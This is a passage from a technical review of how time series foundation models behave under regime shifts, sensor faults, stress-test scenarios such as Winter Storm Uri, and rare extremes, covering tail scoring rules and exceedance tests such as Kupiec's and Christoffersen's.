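Bishi and colleagues also tried *test-time adaptation*. They added a small set of adjustable weights to Chronos-2 and updated them with one training step on each context window, without using any future values. They had registered a prediction that this would reduce the weekend degradation by at least 10%. The adapter lowered the pinball loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data but raised it by 8.3% on weekends. This would make sense if the context window lacked the necessary information, because a model can't learn the Saturday pattern by training on five working days.

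Adaptation has worked better elsewhere. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) corrects forecasts from five TSFMs as data arrive, without access to the models' weights. On two sets of 15-minute readings from electricity transformers, average errors fell by 12% and 13%. On the two hourly sets, they fell by 3.6% on one and rose by 0.3% on the other. In *RACE* (2026), a selective method cut Chronos-2's squared error by 61% in the fifth of cases with the highest errors and left the rest almost unchanged. A less selective version made forecasts in those other cases 27% to 60% worse. An operator who adapts a model should therefore check that its forecasts for ordinary days have not become worse.

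The fix that worked in San Diego was much simpler. Bishi and colleagues chose the forecaster with the lowest validation error for each type of day, which was Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. Over the whole test period, this *timestamp router* had an error of 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone and 18.50 for Graph WaveNet. The router needs past data from every regime, so it cannot help with conditions that have never occurred.

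The study did not test two obvious alternatives: using context windows longer than a week and giving the models calendar information, which Chronos-2 can accept as known-future covariates. Windows of 24 and 48 hours did not solve the problem. Neither alternative is certain to work. In simulated monthly data, *Foundation or Formula?* found that adding the month as a covariate made TimesFM-3 less accurate in seven of eight cases.

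### Coverage when conditions change

Bishi and colleagues compared the nine shifts by point accuracy. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, also measured coverage, using the Los Angeles and Bay Area data. They tested three older models on sensors where congestion is common. They called a forecast period free-flowing if every speed was above 55 mph, congested if every speed was below 25, and a transition otherwise.

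For forecasts up to an hour ahead in the Bay Area, the models' mean absolute error was about 3 mph overall but about 11 mph during transitions. Free-flowing traffic makes up most of the data and keeps the average low. The table shows how often the models' 90% intervals contained the outcome during Bay Area transitions, before and after two corrections.

| Model | No correction | Adaptive conformal inference | Mixed with historical data |
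|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 76.7% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Moirai 1.1 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.2% |

When a road is close to capacity, traffic tends either to keep flowing at around 65 mph or to collapse to below 20 mph, but the models centred their intervals on 30 to 45 mph, speeds that rarely last. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens intervals after misses, hardly helped. Mixing the forecasts with past outcomes that had followed similar speeds at the same sensor worked better because it added the second peak missing from the forecast distribution, although it made the intervals 50% to 80% wider.

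Wang and colleagues define their regimes by what happened after the forecast, which makes the coverage figures look worse than they should. Suppose a road has a 4% chance of a sudden jam. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval can exclude that outcome and so miss every jam. Sampling directly from each sensor's history gave 81.7% coverage in the same transitions, so 90% was probably not a realistic target, but Chronos-Bolt's 54.9% is still far lower. The Seattle results described earlier do not have this problem because the forecasts were grouped by predicted speed. They also showed poor calibration when the model predicted congestion.

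Coverage can recover quickly once a change is inside the context window. *Foundation or Formula?* simulated series whose level jumps by ten times the noise 70% of the way through the context window. On these series, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 83% to 89% of outcomes, depending on series length. The intervals of classical methods were about twice as wide and covered at least 97%, because the jump inflated their estimates of the noise.

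Prediction intervals based on older errors adapt less well when the data shift. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a simulation in which the mean changes. Split conformal intervals with a 90% target covered about 84% of outcomes, while adaptive conformal inference averaged close to 90%.

Recurring regimes can cause similar problems even when the series has no break. For example, the bike rental forecasts in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* had much larger errors in summer, when demand is highest.

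### Are universal models a category error?

*Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues in six steps that failures under changing conditions follow from the very idea of a universal forecaster.

1. Language and images are *modalities*. Each has transformations that preserve meaning, such as moving a cat across a picture, and these shared symmetries let a model transfer what it learns.
2. Time series are only a *container*, a format for times and values. No transformation preserves the rules of every field. Rescaling is harmless for share returns, for example, but can turn a healthy heart trace into a pathological one.
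3. Without shared symmetries, a model has to learn over the space of all possible series. In the worst case, the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of values in a series.
4. Identical histories can have different futures in different fields, so a universal model ends up averaging contradictory forecasts.
5. The model may therefore degenerate into an expensive smoothing filter. Dai and colleagues present this step as an open hypothesis.
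6. A model that uses only past values cannot anticipate outside interventions, so its error has a lower limit that grows with their size.

For forecasting, affine equivariance is a counterexample to the second step. If someone doubles the gain on a heart monitor, the past trace and its future both double, and an equivariant model correctly doubles its forecast. The objection still applies to diagnosis and to forecasts where the absolute level matters, as in the heart rate example.

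The third step describes the worst case over all possible functions, but real series share regularities such as smoothness and daily cycles. Dai and colleagues accept this for related fields and support models built for a group of them, such as energy and traffic. *Foundation or Formula?* tested wider transfer on nine kinds of simulated process, including seasonal series, saturating growth and sporadic demand. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the lowest error on at least one process. So one model can cope with very different processes, but most current models are less robust. The worst ratios for TimesFM-2.5, TiRex, Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt ranged from 2.18 to 3.06, at best only slightly better than automatic ARIMA's 2.22.

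For the fourth step, Dai and colleagues use the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. They say it could come from a share price with a steady upward drift or from a machine approaching a set point of 10 according to

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,10.$$

But going from 1 to 2 requires $\alpha = 8/9$, which makes the next value 2.89, not 3. The example therefore fails for exact data, although noise would make the two cases hard to separate. When the data are ambiguous, a good probabilistic forecast assigns probability to both possible futures, and a specialised model with the same information could not do better. The traffic models failed to do this during transitions, but there both possible futures came from the same field.

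The smoothing-filter hypothesis does not fit the accuracy results well. On fev-bench, Chronos-Bolt's skill score was almost twice that of a combination of statistical methods. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) reports more mixed results on 30 datasets. Foundation models dominated on 16. Classical methods overtook them on six with at most 5% of the training data, and on the other eight with 20% or more.

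The sixth step is correct, but it applies to every model that uses only past values, including specialised ones. On San Diego traffic data, a Graph WaveNet trained only on weekdays did slightly worse at weekends than TimesFM-2.5. Conflict between training data from distant fields cannot explain Graph WaveNet's failure, because it was trained only on San Diego traffic.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models are unusually fragile. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 models on series whose structure had been corrupted. Three foundation models were among the most accurate on clean data but lost the most accuracy on the corrupted series. Overall, the evidence supports using a locally trained model where there are enough data, as Graph WaveNet's results show, but it contradicts the stronger claim that universal forecasting is a category error.

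Dai and colleagues also propose a new measure, *time-to-recovery*, the number of steps after a break until the error returns to its earlier average:

$$\text{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I + k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\},$$

where $t_I$ is the time of the break. Recovery speed is well worth measuring, but this definition lets a single lucky forecast count as recovery. If a model's errors are normally distributed and independent, and a break permanently doubles them, each new error still has a 31% chance of being below the old average. The model would "recover" after about three steps on average. Requiring the average error over a full day or week to return to its earlier level would largely fix this.

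### Reporting results by regime

An evaluation should report error, coverage and model rankings for each regime. The rankings matter because a shift can change which model is best. In San Diego, 5 of the 15 pairs among six forecasters changed order between weekdays and weekends, and Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth. The evaluation should also compare each model's error with that of a simple reference method in the same regime, since some regimes are easier for every method.

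The regimes should depend only on information available when the forecast is made, such as the date, the current load or the weather forecast. Grouping days by actual demand gives even a perfect forecaster poor coverage on the most extreme days.

Confidence intervals also have to reflect how few independent examples of a regime there are. The San Diego test produced about 60 million forecast values per model, but all 716 sensors cover the same period of about 73 days, which includes only about ten Saturdays. When Bishi and colleagues resampled sensors, the weekend ranking never changed, so it looked certain. When they resampled whole days, the 95% interval for the increase in weekend error was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% for TimesFM-2.5. The increase is therefore well established for Chronos-2 but not for TimesFM-2.5, whose interval includes zero.

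Even whole days can be too small a unit for resampling. Days within the same heat wave or epidemic resemble one another, so a grid operator or hospital should resample complete episodes and state how many there were. With only two heat waves on record, no resampling method can give a reliable interval, and the operator should report the result for each heat wave separately.

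## Stress tests built from specified failure scenarios

A grid operator with records of only two heat waves cannot learn much from them about a more severe one. In a stress test, the evaluator creates such a case by changing a recorded or simulated series in a specified way, then measures how much worse the forecasts become. The result is useful only if the change resembles a real failure.

### Noise, random gaps and adversarial changes

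Robustness studies have mostly added independent random noise to the readings, deleted readings at random, or searched for an *adversarial perturbation*, the small change that harms a given model most.

Independent noise largely cancels out when readings are averaged. If 24 hourly readings each have a random error with a standard deviation of 20 megawatts, their average is typically off by only about 4 megawatts, whereas a faulty meter that reads 20 megawatts too high all day shifts the average by 20 megawatts. Random deletion rarely removes all of the latest readings, which matter most. If each reading has a 50% chance of being deleted, the latest 12 all disappear in one case out of 4,096, but a communications failure that began 12 hours ago removes all of them. Adversarial perturbations differ for every model and may not resemble anything that happens to a real meter.

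Continuous gaps, though more realistic, can do less harm than scattered ones. Meyer and colleagues deleted up to 75% of the context window on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks. At 75%, scattered gaps raised CRPS by 56% for t0-alpha, 50% for TiRex and 27% for Chronos-2, while continuous gaps raised it by 42%, 36% and 22%. Scattered gaps did more damage at every deletion rate. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to scattered gaps affecting every patch. These averages do not separate the gaps that last until the forecast begins, which may be much worse.

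Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, specify eight sensor faults, including drift, a stuck sensor and a gap in all channels at once. They vary the severity of each fault from harmless to a fixed maximum and report each model's average squared error under its worst fault. The table shows results for seven channels of electricity transformer data, forecast 96 hours ahead. PatchTST, DLinear and GRU were trained on this dataset.

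| Model | Error on clean data | Error under worst fault | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.566 | 31% |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 25% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 45% |
| Seasonal naive | 0.634 | 0.817 | 29% |
| GRU | 0.664 | 0.707 | 6% |

On clean data, Chronos-2 had 25% less error than GRU, but under the worst fault it had slightly more. The results also depended on the task. When the models forecast only the oil temperature from the same seven inputs, Chronos-2 had the second-smallest relative increase in error of the seven methods tested, and the fault that increased its error most was a weakened signal instead of a stuck sensor.

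### Winter Storm Uri

In February 2021, the extreme cold of Winter Storm Uri led to the largest deliberate power cuts in US history. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official account by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation unavailable for more than two days and had to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died.

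The cold raised heating demand while it froze power plants and gas wells. According to FERC and NERC, frozen instruments accounted for 34.5% of the freezing problems at ERCOT's power plants. When these instruments fail, they can automatically shut down a generating unit. The power cuts then reached gas facilities, most of which were not on the lists of protected customers, and further reduced the fuel supply to power plants.

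A test that treats these failures as independent would badly underestimate the risk of them coinciding. A demand surge and a mass failure of power plants that each have a 5% chance of occurring in a given winter would coincide in one winter out of 400 if they were independent, but in up to one out of 20 if cold weather caused both.

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, use Winter Storm Uri as their leading example of conditions that demand forecasters are not tested for. But ERCOT's expectations of supply were much further off than its demand forecasts. FERC and NERC found that its forecast of peak demand for 15 February was 9% too low five days ahead and only 0.05% too low one day ahead. ERCOT had counted on 7,070 megawatts of wind power at the winter peak, but wind supplied an average of 3,100 during the three days of power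 cuts. The frozen instruments were those inside power plants, not the meters that feed a demand forecast. Uri is good evidence that failures can be linked, but a stress test based on it should cover available generation as well as demand.

Uri also shows that the correct forecast target is not always recorded. The peak demand figure for 15 February, 76,819 megawatts, estimates what customers would have used without the cuts. The highest load ERCOT recorded was 69,871 megawatts, the evening before. If an evaluator used metered consumption as the target, a perfect demand forecast would look up to 20,000 megawatts too high.

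### What a scenario-grounded test specifies

An ordinary test instance consists of an input and a target. Zhao and colleagues propose five components, $(\tilde X, \tilde Y, \Theta, \phi, \delta)$:

- $\tilde X$, the stressed input that the model receives
- $\tilde Y$, the target that belongs to the scenario
- $\Theta$, the scenario parameters, such as the size and duration of a surge
- $\phi$, the *failure operator*, which is the rule that turns the original data into the stressed data
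- $\delta$, a difficulty level calculated from $\Theta$

The evaluator then reports the error for each setting of $\Theta$ instead of one overall average. The proposal is meant to address five blind spots in current benchmarks.

| What benchmarks lack | Example |
|---|---|
| Events with a shape in time | Demand climbs for six hours, peaks and fades |
| Disturbed relations between variables | Two series each look normal but no longer move together |
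| Regime changes combined with missing data | A storm changes consumption and disables meters |
| Cascades | Power cuts stop gas production, which shuts down more power plants |
| Published scenario parameters | The results state how large a surge caused each error |

The parameters that define a failure scenario must meet four requirements. A domain expert must be able to interpret them, which rules out the step size of an adversarial attack. It must be possible to combine them, so that a test can include a surge and a sensor failure together. They must describe how a failure happens, including what triggers it and how it spreads, and not just its probability. Finally, difficulty must rise predictably with the parameters, so that evaluators can test increasing levels of severity.

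The paper overstates some of its claims. It counts a disturbance as a real deployment failure only if it has all five properties, but a single stuck sensor is a real failure even if nothing cascades from it. It also says that no established method exists for tests that are both structured and deliberately constructed, but Windmann and colleagues had published such tests, with explicit parameters and graded severity, five months earlier. The larger gap is in tests of cascades and of changes in the process itself.

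Zhao and colleagues respond to the objection that ever larger training collections will eventually contain enough disasters. They reply that the next disaster will differ from those on record, and that a good forecast of a past one does not show whether the model learned the mechanism or memorised the data. Their reply is a good reason to test large models, but it does not show that the models would fail.

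Another objection is that artificial failures are less realistic than recorded ones. Their answer is that a scenario is realistic if it preserves the structure of a failure, and that developers of self-driving cars already test with constructed scenarios. But this is a position paper without experiments, so it does not establish that scenario tests predict real failures. It also gives no procedure for checking whether a scenario has the right structure. Windmann and colleagues are more careful, saying that their scores cannot certify safety and suggesting field studies that compare model rankings under simulated and recorded faults.

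The third objection is that developers will tune their models to the published parameters. Zhao and colleagues propose keeping some combinations of parameters secret. Keeping whole kinds of failure secret would be safer, because a model could otherwise learn the typical shape of the artificial surges. Windmann and colleagues trained models on seven kinds of fault and tested them on eight others. This training consistently reduced the damage on road traffic data, but on two other datasets it reduced the damage in some training runs and increased it in others, so training on one kind of fault does not reliably help with another.

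Leakage is another reason for the proposal, because no training collection contains the altered inputs. A collection may, however, contain a target that the test leaves unchanged.

### A demand surge with missing readings

Suppose hourly demand is normally 1,000 megawatts, with independent variation of standard deviation 50. The context window covers the last 24 hours, up to hour 0, and the forecast covers the next 12. The failure operator adds a surge of $A$ megawatts that starts 12 hours before the forecast and lasts 24 hours. It then hides the latest share $m$ of the context window:

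$$\tilde d_t = d_t + A \;\text{ for } -12 < t \le 12, \qquad \tilde X = \{\tilde d_t : -24 < t \le -24m\}, \qquad \tilde Y = \{\tilde d_t : 1 \le t \le 12\}.$$

A simple forecaster is enough to show how the test works. It predicts a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the readings it receives. The table gives its mean absolute error and the coverage of its 80% interval, ignoring the small sampling error in the mean and standard deviation.

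| Surge | No readings missing | Latest 25% missing | Latest 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 MW, 80% | 40 MW, 80% | 40 MW, 80% |
| 100 MW | 58 MW, 79% | 71 MW, 66% | 101 MW, 24% |
| 200 MW | 101 MW, 81% | 133 MW, 53% | 200 MW, 0.3% |

Missing readings alone do no harm, and a surge alone leaves coverage near 80% because the jump in the history widens the interval. When they occur together, coverage collapses. With a 200-megawatt surge, the interval is 287 megawatts wide if no readings are missing but only 128 if the gap hides the surge completely, so the forecast looks most certain when the information is worst. Deleting half of the readings at random would leave coverage above 75% for both surges, so a random masking test would miss this failure.

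The table also shows why reporting the whole grid of results is better than reporting a single difficulty level. A 200-megawatt surge without a gap and a 100-megawatt surge with half the readings missing both produce an error of 101 megawatts, but coverage is 81% in one case and 24% in the other.

### Targets and unrealistic failure operators

The target must include the surge, which changes demand, but must stay the same for the gap, which changes only what the model receives. If the evaluator left the surge out of the target, the errors in the 200-megawatt row would be 101, 71 and 40 megawatts, and the forecasts would seem to improve as readings disappeared. Windmann and colleagues keep all targets fixed, which is correct for sensor faults. For the same reason, they exclude process shocks and cascades, where the evaluator would need a simulator to work out what the outcome would have been.

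The covariates in a stress test also have to match the scenario. If a model uses temperature as an input, a simulated surge in heating demand has to be paired with cold temperatures. Otherwise, a model that has correctly learned how temperature affects demand could do worse than one that ignores temperature.

The way a test fills gaps in the data can affect a model's error more than the gaps themselves. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) removed half of the sensor readings at random in data from nuclear fusion research. The errors of two neural sequence models rose by 57% and 85% when the missing values were replaced with zeros, but hardly changed when they were replaced with the last valid reading. Windmann and colleagues also repeat the last reading in their missing-data scenario, although Chronos-2 can accept values marked as missing. Their result therefore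 applies to data systems that fill gaps this way, and a hospital or grid operator should fill gaps in the test as its own system does.

### Controlled changes to simulated series

Simulation avoids the problem of choosing a target, because the same process generates both the past and the future. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) used simulation to test Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*. They argue that when many organisations rely on the same few models, one weakness can affect all of those organisations, so the models need closer scrutiny before use.

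One study simulated six kinds of series, gave the models 200 steps and had them forecast the next 200. For each kind, it set one parameter to six values and reused the same 50 sequences of random noise, so only the parameter could explain a change in the forecasts. It then estimated the parameter twice, once from the input and once from the forecast.

| Series | Parameter varied | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
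|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | drift, −0.05 to 0.05 | close to the input | drift too small |
| First-order autoregressive | persistence, −0.5 to 0.98 | mostly too persistent | mostly too persistent |
| Sine wave | wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | preserved | preserved |
| Trend that reverses regularly | steps between reversals, 5 to 100 | fails from 50 | fails from 25 |
| Build-up and sudden reset | height of reset, 5 to 100 | mostly preserved | smoothed from 25, lost from 50 |
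| Fractional Brownian motion (long-range dependence) | Hurst exponent, 0.15 to 0.85 | too smooth | too smooth |

The evidence does not support Jander and colleagues' conclusion that both models tend to overestimate persistence, or their advice against using either one for autoregressive series. If a series has no persistence, the best point forecast is a flat line at its mean, and both models produced nearly flat lines. The persistence estimated from such a line reflects only its tiny fluctuations. A good point forecast of a jagged series should also be smoother than the series.

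Their preference for Chronos-2 on random walks is doubtful too. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a drift estimated from 200 steps has a standard error of about 0.07, larger than any drift they tested. Most of the apparent drift in the input is therefore due to chance, and a good forecast should discount it, as TimesFM-2.5 did.

The failures on reversing trends are more convincing. With 25 steps between reversals, the input contains seven reversals and very little noise, so TimesFM-2.5 had enough information to continue the pattern. With 100 steps, the input contains only one reversal, too few for any method to recognise a regular pattern. The exact limits for the reset series are uncertain because the published settings must be incomplete. A series that starts at zero and rises by about 0.24 per step, as described, would not reach 50 within 200 steps.

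Changing one parameter while holding the noise fixed is still a good way to find the cause of a failure. The weakness is that the study compares the forecast with the input instead of with the best possible forecast, which is often known for simulated series. For an autoregressive series with mean zero, persistence $\beta$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and last value $y_T$, the outcome $h$ steps ahead follows a normal distribution with

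$$\text{mean } \beta^h y_T \quad\text{and variance}\quad \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta^{2h}}{1-\beta^2}.$$

Comparing a model's quantiles with those of this distribution would show whether its intervals have the right centre and width at each level of persistence.

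## Tail behaviour and rare extremes

A model's 0.99 quantile is hard to check on recorded data because the correct value is unknown and only about one outcome in a hundred exceeds it. With a simulated series, an evaluator can calculate the correct quantile and compare it with the model's. Benchmark scores give the tail so little weight that a model can rank first while badly understating the extremes.

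Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and one forecast matches it exactly. A second, truncated forecast matches it up to the 0.9 quantile, 1.28, but gives no probability to higher values, even though one outcome in ten is higher. Both forecasts get the same score on the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Even the full CRPS, which covers every level, rises only from 0.564 to 0.567, or 0.5%. The increase is small because it depends on the square of the gap between the forecast and true cumulative probabilities, and that gap is at most 0.1 above the 0.9 quantile.

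### Beyond the last quantile or bin

Some software produces forecasts much like the truncated one. The 0.99 quantile that the TiRex and t0-alpha packages report is actually the 0.9 quantile, so outcomes exceed it 10% of the time even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Chronos-T5's outermost bins set a similar limit, but usually much further out.

When a model forecasts by sampling trajectories, quantiles read directly from the samples cannot exceed the largest sample. If the forecast is calibrated, the outcome exceeds the largest of $N$ independent samples with probability $1/(N+1)$. With 100 samples, that is about 1%, so the largest sample is a usable but noisy estimate of the 0.99 quantile. The 0.999 quantile read from the same samples is roughly the same value, so outcomes exceed it about ten times as often as they should.

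For a parametric density, the choice of formula can greatly change the far quantiles. The table shows three distributions of demand that share a median of 1,000 megawatts and a 0.9 quantile of 1,150 megawatts.

| Shape | 0.99 quantile (MW) | 0.999 quantile (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,272 | 1,362 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 1,365 | 1,579 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1,416 | 1,936 |

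A grid operator with a nine-quantile forecast cannot tell which of several possible upper tails is closest to the truth. Chronos-2's learned 0.99 quantile would narrow the choice, but the model does not predict the 0.999 quantile.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) shows why forecasts should not be evaluated only on cases where an extreme occurred, as people tend to do after a disaster. This leaves false alarms out of the score, so always predicting an extreme becomes a good strategy.

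The earlier example $Y = X + e$, where $X$ is what a forecaster can know in advance, shows how strong the effect is. The highest 1% of outcomes lie above 3.29. The table compares the ideal forecast with one that predicts 3.64 every time.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error, highest 1% of outcomes | Mean absolute error, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Always 3.64 | 0.32 | 3.65 |

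In the extreme cases, the useless forecast has about one sixth of the ideal forecast's error. The ideal forecast is too low by 1.9 on average in these cases, because an extreme outcome usually requires a large unpredictable part $e$ as well as a large $X$. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about calibrated forecasts in general. So if a hospital's model underestimated every past surge in admissions, that does not prove the model is faulty.

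Weighting a score by the outcome, so that extremes count more but other cases are kept, still encourages forecasters to depart from the true distribution, according to *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024). Suppose an extreme has a true probability of 1% and its cases count ten times as much as the others. The forecast with the best expected score then gives the extreme a probability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%.

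### Threshold-weighted CRPS

The remedy is to weight the values at which the score compares the forecast with the outcome, and to keep every case in the average. Gneiting and Ranjan introduced this *threshold-weighted CRPS* in 2011:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz, \qquad w(z) = \mathbf{1}\{z > t\}.$$

With this choice of $w$, only the part of the forecast above the threshold $t$ matters. The score equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after raising every value below $t$ to $t$, in both the forecast and the outcome. Days when the outcome stays below $t$ still count, because a forecast that gave a high probability to values above $t$ scores worse on those days. With $t = 3.29$, the ideal forecast in the example has an expected score of 0.004, and the constant prediction of 3.64 has 0.35.

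Meteorologists already use this score to compare AI weather models with physics-based ones, for example in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). But a score that focuses on high values can still be insensitive to an understated tail. The table uses the same two forecasts of a standard normal outcome as before.

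| Expected score | Correct forecast | Truncated at the 0.9 quantile | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.5% |
| twCRPS, $t$ at the 0.9 quantile | 0.0448 | 0.0473 | 5.7% |
| twCRPS, $t$ at the 0.99 quantile | 0.00337 | 0.00339 | 0.5% |
| Pinball loss at level 0.99 | 0.027 | 0.060 | 126% |

Raising the threshold from the 0.9 to the 0.99 quantile makes the fault harder to see, because the score still squares the gap between probabilities, which is now at most 0.01. The pinball loss at level 0.99 more than doubles. It is also a proper score, so it doesn't reward false alarms, and it needs only one quantile from the model. It would be my first choice for testing quantile models, but many of them don't predict that quantile.

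Either score needs care when averaged over many series. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) points out that CRPS gives more weight to forecasts with greater uncertainty, so a large, erratic district can decide the result for the region. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing each district's score by that of a reference forecast.

### Counting exceedances

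To check whether outcomes exceed a 0.99 quantile 1% of the time, an evaluator has to count *exceedances*, the outcomes beyond the quantile. Scores rank models but do not show this rate. Banks have long counted exceedances of *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen, 2024) describes the standard tests.

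Kupiec's test compares the number of exceedances $A$ in $T$ forecasts with the expected rate $\alpha$:

$$\text{LR}_K = 2\ln\frac{(1-A/T)^{T-A}\,(A/T)^{A}}{(1-\alpha)^{T-A}\,\alpha^{A}}.$$

The numerator is the likelihood of the data at the observed rate, and the denominator is the likelihood of the same data at the stated rate. At the 5% level, the test rejects the model if the result is above 3.84.

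In 500 independent forecasts, outcomes exceed a correct 0.99 quantile about five times on average. Kupiec's coverage test at the 5% level rejects the quantile if there are ten or more exceedances, or fewer than two. Nine exceedances give a statistic of 2.6 and ten give 3.9, just above the critical value of 3.84. If the true exceedance rate is 2%, twice the stated rate, ten or more exceedances occur only about 54% of the time.

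| Forecasts | Expected exceedances | Test rejects from | Chance of detecting a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 7 | 24% |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 17 | 78% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 24 | 89% |

At one forecast a day, collecting 1,500 forecasts takes more than four years, longer than most TSFMs have existed. Backtesting on older data provides more cases but brings back the risk of leakage. Adding more series helps less than it would if the series were independent, because one heat wave causes exceedances in every district at once.

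The timing of exceedances matters too. Five in 500 days is the right number, but an operator can cope with five separate shortages more easily than with five in a row. Christoffersen's test checks both the number and whether one exceedance makes another more likely the next day. Let $n_{ij}$ count the days in state $i$ followed by a day in state $j$, where 1 means an exceedance and 0 means none. Then $\pi_{01} = n_{01}/(n_{00}+n_{01})$ is the share of ordinary days followed by an exceedance, $\pi_{11} = n_{11}/(n_{10}+n_{11})$ is the same share for days with an exceedance. With $\pi_{00} = 1-\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10} = 1-\pi_{11}$, the statistic is

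$$\text{LR}_C = 2\Big[\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\ln\pi_{ij} - A\ln\alpha - (T-A)\ln(1-\alpha)\Big].$$

The test rejects above 5.99. For five exceedances in 500 days, Kupiec's statistic is always zero, but Christoffersen's depends on the pattern.

| Pattern of the five exceedances | Christoffersen's statistic |
|---|---|
| All on separate days | 0.1 |
| One consecutive pair | 4.5 |
| Two consecutive pairs | 12.7 |
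| Five days in a row | 36.6 |

The test compares only neighbouring days, so it would miss exceedances that occur every other day. It also assumes each forecast uses the previous outcome. The 24 hourly values of a day-ahead forecast don't meet this condition, and an unexpectedly cold day can push many of the hourly outcomes above their forecast quantiles even if the model is right. An evaluator can instead apply the test to one value per day, such as the daily peak.

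### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate quantiles that have too few exceedances to count. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

$$P(Y > u + x \mid Y > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. A negative $\xi$ means that there is a highest possible value, zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive $\xi$ gives a heavier one. If outcomes exceed $u$ 10% of the time, the quantile at a higher level $\tau$ is

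$$q_\tau = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{0.1}{1-\tau}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

A user of a nine-quantile model could set $u$ to the predicted 0.9 quantile and fit $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to the amounts by which past outcomes exceeded it. The results below use $u = 1{,}150$ and $\sigma = 50$ megawatts.

| $\xi$ | 0.99 quantile (MW) | 0.999 quantile (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1,242 | 1,300 |
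| 0 | 1,265 | 1,380 |
| 0.2 | 1,296 | 1,528 |

The method uses the data more efficiently than counting, because 500 forecasts provide about 50 exceedances of a 0.9 quantile. But the standard error of $\xi$ is then still about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish reliably between the last two rows. In this example, the estimate of the 0.99 quantile would still be fairly certain, while the estimate of the 0.999 quantile could be wrong by 150 megawatts or more. The method also assumes that the size of the exceedances does not depend on conditions, which may not hold during a heat wave.

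Extreme value theory can also help during training. Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček (2026), in *EVEREST*, argue that standard losses give a network little signal from the far tail, so they add a generalised Pareto term to the loss of a solar-flare forecaster. They apply the term to the network's internal scores for whether a flare will occur, not to its strength, and drop it after training. The term therefore cannot supply a TSFM's missing quantiles.

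### Tail coverage in the calibration studies

Adler and colleagues' appendix on tails covers only the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. YingLong, whose intervals tend to be too narrow, did relatively worse at these quantiles than over all nine levels, while ARIMA, whose intervals are too wide, did relatively better. ARIMA's improvement is partly due to the limits on coverage error, since a 0.9 quantile that is too high can miss its target coverage by at most 10 percentage points, while one that is too low can miss by up to 90. Adler and colleagues recommend testing the 0.001 and 0.999 quantiles in future.

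*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests forecasts further into the tails, using one model for each type of output. The table shows the average absolute coverage error in percentage points, calculated at each forecast step on 42 datasets.

| Model | 0.01 quantile | 0.05 quantile | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
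| Chronos-2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 13.3 | 14.3 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Sundial | 15.4 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 12.8 |

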